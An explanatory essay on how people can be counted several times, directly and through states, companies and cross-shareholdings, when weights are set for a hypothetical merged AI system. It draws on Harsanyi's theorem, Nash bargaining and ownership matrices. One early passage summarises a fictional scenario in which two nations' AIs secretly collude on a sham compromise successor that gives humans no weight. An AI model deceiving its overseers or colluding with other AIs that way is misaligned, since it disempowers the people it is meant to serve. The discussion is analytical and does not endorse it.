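# Double counting people who are represented both directly and through states and companies in a merged AI system

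## What a merged AI system is and whom it might serve

A merged AI system is one that several parties build together, or let their own AI systems build, to pursue a weighted combination of their aims. The parties could be people, companies or states. Nobody has built such a system, and the literature on it is mostly about how very capable AIs might cooperate, with little on how to count the people behind them. Counting them is difficult because a person can be represented both directly and through the state she is a citizen of and the companies she partly owns, often without thinking about it. If the state and the companies get a weight in the merged system alongside her, her interests may be counted two or three times while a neighbour's are counted once.

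### Why AIs might merge

An early account of merging is Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a short message to SL4, a mailing list on advanced AI. Dai, a computer engineer, began with two ordinary corporations that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some deals because each firm knows things the other does not. Merging saves some of those costs but raises agency costs, because managers and staff do not want exactly what the owners want, so the owners have to pay, watch and audit them for as long as the firm exists.

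Dai thought the balance would favour merging for two AIs. They would create a third AI that tries to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions (their aims, written as numbers), then hand it all their information and physical assets. Trading would still carry the costs of trade, whereas the third AI has no private interests to police, so merging avoids the lasting agency costs of a merged firm. While building the new AI, the two originals only have to verify that it will optimise the function they agreed on. Dai thought this much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running.

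He concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily until only one was left. Minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves could get much the same result if each adopted the common function and someone trustworthy enforced the agreement. He noticed that this process may stop at two groups, since they would have no third party to enforce an agreement between them. He also saw a weakness in the argument because it treats an intelligence as an optimiser, a view he had argued against. He replied that once a mind has satisfied the goals that do not fit the model, such as finding answers to philosophical questions, its work on the remaining goals can look like optimisation. This reply is weak for AI systems based on language models, which have no explicit utility function that two of them could average.

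A later version of the idea depends less on mathematics and makes states the main parties. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, describes how the AIs of the United States and China design a joint successor that carries out a compromise between the two sides and then replaces both originals. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider such a design impossible today, but expect it to become easy once developers can make a superintelligence follow a written specification, because a treaty can then serve as the specification. Replacing the originals would still be tricky, since each side has to check that the other is really switching over. The replacement process also gives each side some protection against betrayal. A state that defects when the replacement is 30 per cent complete has to fight the 30 per cent of its own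 infrastructure that already runs the new system, as well as everything its adversary has.

In the story, the successor's official purpose is for America and China to flourish, "along with everyone else". "America" could mean the government, the population or the companies that built the American AI, and the counting problem starts with that ambiguity. The deal turns out to be a sham, because the two AIs have aims that nobody intended and compromise only between those aims, giving people no weight at all. Counting people twice is therefore a worry only if the AIs faithfully represent the people and organisations they act for, which they may well fail to do.

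Today's AI systems are on the trading side of Dai's choice. Agents based on language models already act for individuals and organisations, and researchers have begun to study how such agents bind themselves to deals. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces CT-Bench, a benchmark in which self-interested agents face a bargaining task, draft contracts in forms ranging from formal to natural language, and negotiate the terms. Under a contract, each side keeps its own agent, assets and aims. The stronger side may get better terms, but the parties do not have to agree on a numerical weight for a person relative to a company, as they would in a merger.

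### Utility functions, weights and parties

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes its holder prefers. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) formally defines it as a function from the possible values of a set of variables to the real numbers. One such variable could be the number of bicycles in the world, which one agent may want to maximize and another to minimize.

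A party is anyone, person or collective, whose utility function goes into the merged system. A party's weight is the factor by which the system multiplies that party's function before adding up. With two parties the system maximises

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where w₁ + w₂ = 1.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi recommends that a merged system maximize a fixed weighted sum of the parties' utilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) started from this theorem and considered parties that are "perhaps states, companies, or individuals". He showed that fixed weights can serve the parties badly when they hold different beliefs about the world.

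Suppose the system has to choose between two plans. The first plan scores 10 for party 1 and 2 for party 2, and the second scores 4 and 7. With equal weights, the totals are 6 and 5.5, so the system picks the first plan. If party 1's weight falls to 0.4 and party 2's rises to 0.6, the totals become 5.2 and 5.8, and the system picks the second. A party that gains an extra tenth of the total weight because its interests also reach the system through another channel can therefore change the decision, even if no one meant to give it that influence.

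Weights mean little until the parties agree on a common scale for their utilities, because doubling all of a party's utility numbers has the same effect as doubling its weight relative to everyone else's.

### Four kinds of claimant and one nurse

Four groups could plausibly ask for a weight. Citizens can point out that the system will govern much of their lives. Shareholders paid for assets that go into the merger. States control territory, law and armed force, and could stop the merger. Companies develop the AI systems and run the data centres.

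All of these claims trace back to the same people. Take Ana, a nurse who pays into a pension fund. The fund owns shares in several hundred companies, one of which built an AI that is about to be merged. Ana has never bought a share, but she has her own claim as one of the people the system will affect. Her state has a claim on behalf of its citizens, including her. The fund has a claim as a shareholder, and it holds its shares to pay pensions like hers. The company also has a claim, and part of any profit it makes goes to the fund and eventually to Ana. If her state also owns shares in the company through a public investment fund, the company's claim also reaches her through the state.

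Having four or five paths does not necessarily give Ana four or five times the influence of someone with one. She can vote her government out, but she has no vote at the company's general meeting, where the fund's managers vote instead. Her state may follow policies that she voted against. The company may lobby for something that helps her as a future pensioner and hurts her as a nurse. Her influence through the company is probably very small, and it may even work against what she wants overall. But she does have some, while her neighbour, who drives a taxi and has no pension, has none, and the company's founder, who owns a fifth of the shares, has enormously more through the same path.

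The interests of shareholders and companies overlap even if we set pensioners aside. If a company's only aim is profit, and profit is all its shareholders want from it, then giving weight to both the company and its shareholders, as shareholders, counts the same aim twice.

These paths are also less secure than they look, because shares and pensions are legal claims. The economist Robin Hanson compared the age of very capable robots to retirement in a foreign country, where the newcomer has few skills to offer and mostly needs the locals to respect property rights. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai replied that AIs which can merge their utility functions have no reason to use law to keep the peace among themselves, so efforts to carry today's legal institutions over into that age would probably be futile. If he is right, shareholders and pension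 savers have a strong motive to get their claims written into the weights at the moment of merging, since they could not count on a court to uphold them afterwards.

Companies might also disappear as separate parties before any states merge. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Dai argued that AIs could avoid most of the same coordination costs without explicit utility functions, for instance if all the workers in a firm were copies of one AI that serves the chief executive. Firms could then grow far beyond their present size. He thought it quite plausible that some countries would anticipate this, nationalise all their productive resources and put them under a single AI. In such a country, Ana's fund would have no shares to hold, so she would be represented only through her own weight and the state's. Dai added that the AI might answer to a supreme leader or a small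 group, in which case the state's weight would do very little for her.

### Collectives and group agents

A state, a company and a pension fund are all collectives, or organisations made up of people. Some collectives are also group agents, meaning that their structure gives them beliefs and aims, which they act on as a unit. A company's board, for example, gathers information, adopts a strategy, keeps to it when individual directors leave and carries it out through staff. The passengers on a bus do none of this as a group, and neither do the world's shareholders.

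People often talk as if countries and firms wanted things. Jørgensen and colleagues regard such talk as an approximation that can still help with prediction. Under their test, a group counts as a collective agent if an observer can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. The group needs no leader, and its members can have different objectives. Anything maximises a utility function that gives every outcome the same number, so they reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for something that behaves differently in at least two settings. They also treat collective agency as a matter of degree, and measure how far various voting mechanisms turn a set of voters into one agent.

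Philosophers usually require more than successful prediction. In *Group agency and social ontology*, List summarizes a book he wrote with the philosopher Philip Pettit. They hold that good social science often has to ascribe intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, to groups as well as individuals, but that group agency rests on "individualistic" foundations.

The distinction matters in a merger because every party has to supply a utility function. A group agent can supply one that fits its own conduct, at least roughly. A collective that is not an agent has only its members' utility functions, which someone would first have to combine. But neither account of group agency shows that a group agent deserves a weight. A company may pursue market share steadily and predictably, yet it remains an open question whether its success matters apart from its effects on customers, staff and owners.

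### Present and extrapolated preferences

The parties also have to choose whether each person's utility function represents what she wants now or her extrapolated preferences, which are what she would want if she knew more, had considered more arguments and understood herself better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article on a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice when the refrigerator holds only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because your friend would want it if they knew there was no orange juice.

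The counting problem arises either way, because extrapolation changes the content of Ana's utility function but doesn't determine how often, or with what weight, that function enters the total. A comment under the Arbital article lists alternative ways to weight extrapolated preferences: equal weight for every living person, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, or weight in proportion to current influence. Better-informed parties might come to agree, and the weights would not matter if they all wanted exactly the same thing. But the commenter gives a good reason to doubt that they would agree on everything. Many people care about the world at large as well as their own lives, and satisfying any such preference uses resources that could have gone toward satisfying another.

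Suppose a merged system gives one weight to Ana and another to her state. The second weight would seem to be a counting error if the state's utility function were only a tally of what its citizens want, but it could be justified if it represents something that Ana's own weight leaves out.

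## How one person enters the total several times

Suppose a state's utility function really is only a tally of what its citizens want. Any weight the merged system gives the state then passes straight through to the citizens, on top of the weight they already have as individuals. A company that wants only what its owners want works the same way. For such a collective, the utility function is an average of the members' functions:

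U_g = s₁U₁ + s₂U₂ + … + sₙUₙ, where s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1.

Here s₁ is the first person's share in collective g, s₂ the second person's, and so on. In a state with four equal citizens each share is a quarter. In a company, a person's share could be the fraction of the stock she owns. If we substitute these averages into the merged system's weighted sum and collect everything that multiplies one person's utility function, we get her total weight:

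total weight of i = direct weight of i + Σ (weight of g × i's share in g),

where the sum runs over every collective g. Each term in the sum is an indirect weight.

### Ten people, two states and one company

Ten people each have a direct weight of 1. Four are citizens of state A and six are citizens of state B, and each state has a weight of 5. One company also has a weight of 5, and two citizens of A each own half of it. The merged system has to choose between X and Y. A's citizens all want X and B's citizens all want Y. Everyone cares equally strongly, so each person's utility is 1 for the option she wants and 0 for the other.

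If only people count, Y wins 6 to 4. If the collectives also have weights, state A and the company each add 5 points to X, and state B adds 5 to Y, so X wins 14 to 11.

| | Number of people | Direct weight | Through the state | Through the company | Total weight | Part of all weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen of A with shares | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 19% |
| Citizen of A without shares | 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 9% |
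| Citizen of B | 6 | 1 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.83 | 7.3% |

The citizens of A who own no shares are on the winning side, and the system counts each of them twice. Yet each has only 9 per cent of the total weight, less than the 10 per cent she would have if the system counted only people. Being counted more times therefore does not reliably give a person more weight.

The weights are unequal for two reasons. First, the states have the same weight although B has more citizens, which slightly favours A. With the states alone, Y would still win by 11 to 9. Second, the company adds weight to only one side, and any company weight above 2 reverses the decision.

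Unequal weights do not reverse every decision, because the result also depends on how much each person stands to gain or lose. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) repeats an example about five children in a kindergarten. Option x gives four of them 1001 toys each, and option y gives them 1000 each. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. If death scores 0, the best outcome scores 1, and losing one toy lowers the score by 0.001, then the four children together gain 0.004 from x and the fifth loses about 1. A system would choose x only if it counted each of the four more than about 250 times as heavily as the fifth. In the ten-person example, the largest total weight is only about 2.6 times the smallest, so the duplication can reverse a decision only if the combined stakes on one side are less than about 2.6 times those on the other.

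The formula assumes that a collective's utility is the average of its members' utilities, but governments often don't average their citizens' preferences. Suppose two of B's six citizens switch to wanting X. B's average is then 4/6 for Y and 2/6 for X, so its weight of 5 splits into 3.33 points for Y and 1.67 for X. A government that adopts the majority's view would instead put all 5 points behind Y. The formula would still give the two dissenters an indirect weight of 0.83 each, but that weight would count toward Y. For a state like this, the formula gives the weight that the government exercises in a citizen's name, which may be quite different from the benefit she gets.

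### When duplication is harmless

If we move one citizen from B to A and remove the company, both states have five citizens, and each still has a weight of 5. Everyone then has a direct weight of 1 and an indirect weight of 1, for a total of 2. The system counts every person twice, but it makes the same decisions as if it counted everyone once, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which option ranks first.

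States of different sizes can be harmless too. If A has four citizens and B has six, giving the states weights of 4 and 6 would also give everyone a total of 2. A company would do no harm if everybody owned the same fraction of it. Counting people twice is therefore a problem only when it gives some people a larger total than others.

This condition is easy to break. If a stateless person joined the two equal states, she would have a total weight of 1 while everybody else had 2, even though nobody had taken any weight from her.

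Equal duplication may also become unequal if the parties hold different beliefs. Critch showed that if a system's policy cannot be made better for one party without making it worse for another, the system must judge each party's prospects by that party's own beliefs. Over time, it must also shift weight towards the parties whose beliefs better predicted what it observed. Suppose state A's forecasters gave what happened twice the probability that state B and all ten citizens gave it. A's weight then rises from 5 to 10 relative to the others. On later questions where everyone agrees about the probabilities, a citizen of A has a total weight of 3 and a citizen of B has 2. The citizens of A gain even though they predicted nothing better themselves, because their state was a separate party with its own forecasts.

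### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual argument for adding up weighted utilities is a theorem from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. The theorem is about lotteries, which are options with uncertain outcomes, such as an even chance of X or Y. It assumes that each individual ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that the group, here the merged system, does too. Expected utility is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

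The remaining assumption is a version of the Pareto principle that connects the group to its individuals. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, separates what follows from weaker and stronger versions:

- If the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual functions plus a constant. Some of the weights may be negative.
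- If the group also ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, we can take the weights to be zero or more.
- If, in addition, the group strictly prefers a lottery that somebody prefers and nobody opposes, we can take every weight to be positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use an example about fruit to explain where the addition comes from. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, it decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. In both lotteries, each person has an even chance of getting the fruit they like and otherwise gets a coconut. The two lotteries are therefore equally good for each person and, by the Pareto principle, equally good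 overall.

Let the outcome where both get coconuts be worth 0. The lottery in which they win or lose together is worth half the value of pleasing both. The other lottery is worth half the value of pleasing Ann alone plus half the value of pleasing Bob alone. Since the lotteries are equally good, pleasing both must be worth the sum of pleasing Ann and pleasing Bob.

An egalitarian could reject the step that treats the two lotteries as equally good, because one leaves Ann and Bob equally well off however the coin lands and the other never does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention critics who accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are uncertain. For these critics, the argument for a weighted sum fails regardless of the weights.

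The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) calls this assumption implicit and notes that the theorem fails when people have their own subjective probabilities. This is why Critch needed a different rule.

Hosoya (2023), in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories*, raises a further doubt about what the numbers measure. Expected-utility numbers come from a person's choices between lotteries, while another kind of utility function measures how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. Hosoya proved that, under some further conditions, the two kinds of number must coincide for everybody if Harsanyi's theorem and a parallel theorem about strength of preference both hold for the same society. Since the two seem quite different, Hosoya concluded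 that one of Harsanyi's axioms is much stronger than it looks. If so, we should be careful about reading a total weight of 4.75 as the importance the system gives to the strength of someone's preferences.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that there should be many AI systems, each following norms for its role that the people concerned have negotiated. There would then be no total weight to calculate. But someone would still have to decide whether a company takes part in the negotiations alongside its owners, so I expect a similar problem there.

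### Who counts as an individual in the theorem

Harsanyi intended the individuals in his theorem to be people. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk treat his Pareto condition as a form of ethical individualism, and quote his description of what it excludes, including "the separate interests of a superindividual state". *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post that applies the theorem to an AI serving humanity's extrapolated preferences, also starts by assigning numbers to people, but not to states or companies.

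The mathematics does not require this, however, because an individual in the proof is just a utility function. A negotiator could put a state on the list and the proof would still hold. If the state's function is an average of its citizens' functions, the state is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its citizens are, so the condition "everyone on the list is indifferent" covers the same cases as before. The result is again a weighted sum of people's utilities. The state would add something new to the sum only if part of its function could not be reproduced by any combination of its citizens' functions.

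Applying the theorem inside a collective also shows when the total-weight formula is valid. If a state ranks lotteries by expected utility, and ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every citizen likes it at least as much, then the state's utility function must be a weighted sum of its citizens' utility functions, with no negative weights. Unless the state is indifferent between all lotteries, we can rescale these weights to add up to 1, which gives the shares in the formula. The shares can be unequal. If a government cares twice as much about each person in the capital as about each person in the provinces, each person in the capital receives twice as much of the state's weight in the merged system.

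Real states will not satisfy the Pareto principle exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the principle still leave a group's utility function close to a weighted sum. The formula should therefore be roughly right for a state that departs only slightly from its citizens' unanimous preferences, but the result does not guarantee this for a state that often overrides them.

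### Many lists of weights for the same system

Harsanyi's theorem guarantees that a set of weights exists, but not that it is unique. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) explain that an extra condition, Independent Prospects, makes the weights unique up to a common positive factor. The condition requires that, for each individual, there is a pair of lotteries that matters only to that individual. Counting everyone the same number of times is harmless because it changes only the common factor.

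A collective whose utility is an average of its members' cannot meet this condition, because every pair of lotteries that matters to the state matters to at least one citizen. The condition also fails for a citizen with a share in the state, because anything that matters to her matters a little to the state too. Different lists of weights can therefore describe the same merged system. Here are four for state A in the ten-person example, with the company and state B unchanged:

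| Direct weight of each citizen of A | Weight of state A | Total weight of a citizen of A without shares | Total weight of a citizen of A with shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| 0 | 9 | 2.25 | 4.75 |
| −1 | 13 | 2.25 | 4.75 |

All four systems make the same decision in every case. In the last one, each citizen of A has a negative direct weight, but this harms nobody because the state's larger weight makes up for it. Hosoya makes the general point that when the utility functions are not independent of each other, the weights need not all be positive, even if the group satisfies the Pareto principle.

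Arguing about whether state A "has a weight" is pointless as long as its utility is only an average of its citizens' utilities. A treaty could give states no weight and still favour A's citizens through their direct weights, or give every state a large weight and still treat everybody equally. Anyone checking for overcounting has to work out each person's total weight, not just list the parties and their weights.

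Even total weights can be hard to infer from what the system does. In the choice between X and Y, A's four citizens want the same thing, so an observer can see only that the system gives X 14 points. The observer would need to see a decision on which the two shareholders and their fellow citizens disagree to find out that 9.5 of those points belong to the shareholders.

Weights also depend on the common scale the parties choose for their utilities, so giving everyone a weight of 1 guarantees nothing by itself. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* describes this as a long-standing criticism of Harsanyi's theorem and shows that the weights can often be identified separately if one gives up expected utility.

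Economists who want equal weights usually add an axiom called anonymity, under which swapping people's preferences doesn't change the group's ranking. Peitler and Schlag combine it with a strong Pareto principle, expected utility and weakened versions of two independence conditions from Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. The result is an unweighted sum of utilities in which each individual's worst option scores 0 and the best scores 1. "Worst" and "best" refer to the options now available in one version of the result, and to all possible options in the other.

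Anonymity settles the weights only once we know who counts as an individual. If we apply it to all thirteen parties in the example, each of the ten people, the two states and the company gets a weight of 1, and Y wins by 7 to 6. A shareholder then has a total weight of 1.75 and a citizen of B has 1.17, so people are still treated unequally even though the parties have equal weights. If the two shareholders split their business into three companies, and each became a party, X would win by 8 to 7 without any change in what anybody wants.

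Putting every party on a scale from 0 to 1 also gives a divided collective more influence. Take the version of state B in which four citizens want Y and two want X. Its average is one third for X and two thirds for Y. Stretching these values to 0 and 1 triples the difference between the options, which has the same effect as tripling the state's weight. State B then counts as much toward Y as if all six citizens wanted it. The rule is meant to treat individuals alike, but applying it to a state as if it were an individual removes the disagreement among its citizens from the calculation.

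### Companies that own companies

People often hold shares through several layers. Ana's pension fund owns companies that may own parts of other companies, and some companies own parts of each other. Her indirect weight depends on the whole chain of ownership.

Take two firms with assets worth 10 each, where each firm owns half of the other. People outside the two firms own the remaining halves. A firm's book value is the value of its own assets plus the value of its stake in the other firm:

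V₁ = 10 + ½V₂ and V₂ = 10 + ½V₁.

The solution is V₁ = V₂ = 20. Together the firms have a book value of 40, although the underlying assets are worth only 20. The outside owners hold half of each firm, so their claims are worth 10 + 10 = 20, which correctly matches the value of the assets.

Firm 1 has an asset of 10 on its books. Firm 2 owns half of firm 1, so it adds 5 to its own books. Firm 1 owns half of firm 2, so it adds half of that 5, which is 2.5, and so on. The series 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … comes to 20, and firm 2's asset produces another 20 in the same way. The books therefore total 40, which is 20 more than the two assets are worth.

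Elliott, Golub and Jackson (2012), in *Financial Networks and Contagion*, give the general calculation, which they credit to Brioschi, Buzzacchi and Colombo (1989) and to Fedenia, Hodder and Triantis (1994). Let p be the list of asset prices and D the table of which organisation directly holds how much of each asset. C is the table of cross-holdings, where row i and column j hold the fraction of organisation j that organisation i owns. Then

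V = Dp + CV, so V = (I − C)⁻¹Dp,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse (I − C)⁻¹ adds up every chain of ownership, however long. To remove the inflation, Elliott and colleagues multiply each book value by the fraction of the organisation that outsiders own. They put those fractions on the diagonal of a table Ĉ and get the market values

v = ĈV = Ĉ(I − C)⁻¹Dp.

The product A = Ĉ(I − C)⁻¹ shows how much of each firm's assets each group of outside owners has a claim to. The *Online Appendix* (2014) by Elliott, Golub and Jackson calculates A for the two firms above. The outside owners of firm 1 have a claim to two thirds of firm 1's assets and one third of firm 2's, and the outside owners of firm 2 have the reverse. Each column of A adds up to 1, so the calculation assigns every asset to outside owners exactly once.

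This matters for a merger if companies get weights in proportion to their value. Suppose the two firms above join a merged system with a third firm that has assets of 20 and no stake in any other firm. If the weights are based on book value, the two linked firms together get 40 and the third gets 20, although the linked firms' combined assets are also 20. With market values, each side gets 20. The inflation would cancel only if all companies were linked by shareholdings to the same degree, just as double counting cancels when everyone is counted equally often.

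The same inverse traces weights back to people. Let d be the list of direct weights, w the list of the collectives' weights, and S the table of the shares that people hold directly in each collective. The total weights are

d + S(I − C)⁻¹w.

If state A instead owned a fifth of the company in the ten-person example, and the two shareholders owned two fifths each, the company's weight of 5 would be split into 2 for each shareholder and 1 for state A, which would pass on 0.25 to each of its citizens. Each shareholder would then have a total weight of 4.5, each of the other two citizens of A would have 2.5, and each citizen of B would still have 1.83. Anyone who looked only at the shareholder register would miss the 0.25 that each of the two citizens of A without shares gets from the company.

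The claims that result from longer chains can be very hard to guess. In a three-firm example from the appendix, firm 2 directly owns only 10 per cent of firm 3, but it also owns 85 per cent of firm 1, which owns 75 per cent of firm 3. After all the loops are counted, the outside owners of firm 2 have a claim to 66 per cent of firm 3's own assets. Outsiders own only 5 per cent of firm 1, so most of what it holds passes through to the owners of other firms. The same matrix is still used, for instance in *Financial Contagion Networks as Annealing-Ready Ising Systems* (2026), a study of failing banks and bailouts.

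The calculation works only if ownership can be traced to outside owners. The textbook *Economic Networks* (2022) assumes that outsiders own part of every firm. Elliott and colleagues note that a slightly weaker condition is enough, in which a chain of ownership leads from each organisation to one with outside owners. If two firms owned each other completely, the inverse would not exist. Any weight a merged system gave those firms would represent nobody, because no person would own either firm, even indirectly.

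Debt is harder to trace than shares. A shareholder gains or loses a fixed fraction of every change in a company's value. A lender gets the same repayment whether the company does well or very well, and shares its losses only when the company cannot pay in full. Elliott and colleagues therefore apply their fixed fractions to debt only as an approximation, for organisations that cannot meet their obligations. If Ana's fund lends money to the company as well as owning shares in it, the loan adds almost nothing to her stake in the company while it is healthy but a considerable amount when it is close to failing, so no single number can represent her share in both situations.

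## How bargaining between people and their own organisations sets the weights

The total-weight formula takes the weights as given. But a party that can refuse to merge will want a say in its own weight, so negotiation may set the weights instead of a principle of fairness. A party's result in a negotiation depends on what it could have without a deal and on how many negotiators its side has. An organisation that negotiates alongside its own members can change both.

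### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard model of bargaining in 1950. It has a set of feasible outcomes, each of which gives every party a payoff, and a disagreement point, which lists what the parties get if the talks fail. Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007), in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure*, define the Nash solution as the feasible outcome that maximises

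(x₁ − d₁)(x₂ − d₂) … (xₙ − dₙ),

where xᵢ is party i's payoff under the deal and dᵢ is its payoff at the disagreement point. Each bracket is one party's gain. Outcomes that leave anyone worse off than no deal do not qualify.

Suppose Dora, Emil and Finn can divide one unit of computing time if all three agree, and get nothing if they don't. Their payoffs are the amounts they receive, x, y and z. The product xyz is largest when each gets 1/3. If Dora could secure 0.4 without an agreement, the parties would divide the remaining 0.6 equally, so she would get 0.6 and the others 0.2 each.

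Suppose Emil and Finn bargain only as a bloc, through a delegate who cares about their total, b = y + z. With two bargainers, the product xb is largest when each side gets 1/2. Emil and Finn then get a quarter each, less than the third each would have had by bargaining separately. This is the joint-bargaining paradox, which Harsanyi described in 1977.

In the last case, Emil and Finn keep their own seats and their bloc gets a further one. The four payoffs are x, y, z and y + z, so the parties maximise

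x · y · z · (y + z).

For any total b, the product yz is largest when Emil and Finn split b equally, which makes yz equal to b²/4. Since x = 1 − b, the whole expression becomes b³(1 − b)/4. Its derivative, (3b² − 4b³)/4, is zero at b = 3/4.

| Who has a seat | Dora gets | Emil and Finn get together |
|---|---|---|
| Dora, Emil, Finn | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Dora, the bloc | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Dora, Emil, Finn, the bloc | 1/4 | 3/4 |

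Replacing members' personal seats with a bloc seat reduces their combined share by a sixth of the unit, while adding a bloc seat to their personal seats increases it by a twelfth. If Emil and Finn were the only citizens of a state and the only owners of a company, and both organisations had seats, the pair would get 4/5 of the unit.

The total-weight formula gives the same figures. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of its factors, where every seat has a weight of 1. The bloc's seat passes half its weight to each of its members, Emil and Finn, so they have total weights of 1.5 each and Dora has 1. The shares of Emil, Finn and Dora are therefore 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4.

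If the merged system added up the amounts of computing time rather than their logarithms, equal weights would make it indifferent between all divisions, and unequal weights would make it give everything to whoever had the largest weight. Critch noted that weights alone cannot determine a particular point when the set of best outcomes has a flat edge like this one, and suggested adjusting the utility functions slightly to make the edge curve.

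### Groups that bargain with each other

The paradox arises under more than one formula. In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues treat a coalition as an "institutional player" whose preferences combine those of its members. In their solution, each person's gain in the Nash product has an exponent of one divided by the size of her group, so the exponents within a group add up to 1 whatever its size. Bergantiños and colleagues proved that five other ways of sharing gains between groups give the same answer in bargaining problems.

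All of them satisfy a condition that Bergantiños and colleagues call coalitional symmetry. When groups divide one unit that needs everybody's consent, each group gets the same total regardless of its size. This is plausible for a firm and a trade union, since either can block the deal, but much less plausible for dividing something between a country of 80 million people and a country of one million.

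*Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) characterises a family of solutions in which the power of a group with c members is proportional to c^α, for some constant α of zero or more. With α = 0, Emil and Finn's bloc counts as one person and gets 1/2. With α = 1, it counts as two and gets 2/3. An extra seat would give the bloc 3/4, or three times Dora's power, which corresponds to an α of about 1.58. The pair would then have more power than a rule proportional to size would give it. For a group of 100, adding one seat to the hundred corresponds to an α of only about 1.002.

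Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, reports Chae and Heidhues's explanation for why members lose by uniting, which is that people who merge into one bargainer give up several "rights to talk" in exchange for one. Vidal-Puga built a model in which they keep those rights. A randomly chosen member of each coalition proposes a division, and the other members accept or reject it. If every coalition accepts its own member's proposal, one of these proposals is chosen at random and the other coalitions vote on it. After a rejection there is some risk that the proposer, or the proposer's whole coalition, drops out. A proposal's chance of selection is proportional to the coalition's size, so each person is equally likely to make the proposal put to the other coalitions. In an earlier version of the model, every coalition's proposal had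 the same chance.

This change reverses the result in an example with three people, two of whom have private information that makes it harder for them to cooperate. Under the earlier rule, each member of the pair expects 109/96 when bargaining alone and 108/96 when the pair bargains as a unit. If they keep their rights to talk when bargaining as a unit, each expects 112/96.

Vidal-Puga's last example is closer to the case of a person and her company. Two people must agree on how to divide one unit, and each expects half. A third player, who contributes nothing to any agreement, then joins one of them. In Vidal-Puga's model, the person left alone gets 4/12, the one with a partner gets 7/12, and the partner gets 1/12. The pair together gets 2/3, up from the 1/2 that one of them expected alone. If the partner is a shell company owned by the person it joins, she gets the whole 2/3. The Nash product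 also gives 2/3 to one of two people when she has a second seat.

Uniting can also help or make no difference. Chae and Heidhues found that a coalition can profit when the bargaining is not "pure", meaning that some smaller group could gain without everyone's consent. Imai points out in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem* that the paradox depends on forcing the members to act as a single player. In earlier work, Imai and Naoki Watanabe showed that when payoffs are linear in money and members may still act individually, forming coalitions doesn't change how the money is divided. With non-linear payoffs it can. In one of Imai's examples, a pair who would get half the money between them by bargaining separately get only a third through a single representative, but two thirds if they sign a contract that makes one of them a tougher bargainer.

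A company's shareholders and a state's citizens can usually still act for themselves, so the paradox does little to prevent overrepresentation in a merger. Members would lose influence only if the organisation's seat replaced their own, and in the arrangements that raise the double-counting problem, they keep their own seats alongside the organisation's.

### What happens to a doubled weight over time

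Critch's theorem, under which the system shifts weight towards the parties that predict well, does not specify how the starting weights are set. Even a policy that serves one party and ignores the other satisfies it. Critch notes that a full account of negotiation would have to add, among other things, the parties' alternatives to a deal.

Once the parties have chosen their starting weights, the theorem says how the system must use them. After a series of observations, the priority of party j's expected utility is

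wⱼ × Pⱼ(observations),

where wⱼ is the starting weight and Pⱼ is the probability that party j's own beliefs gave to those observations, taking the system's actions as given. The starting weight remains in the formula as a constant factor. If it doubles, the party's priority relative to every other party is twice what it would have been, after one observation or after a million.

Critch illustrates the theorem with Alice and Bob, whose robot will find a cake and either give it to one of them or split it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10 per cent chance that it will look green. Bob believes the opposite. They can in effect bet on the colour by having the robot give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects 27, compared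 with 20 from always splitting it.

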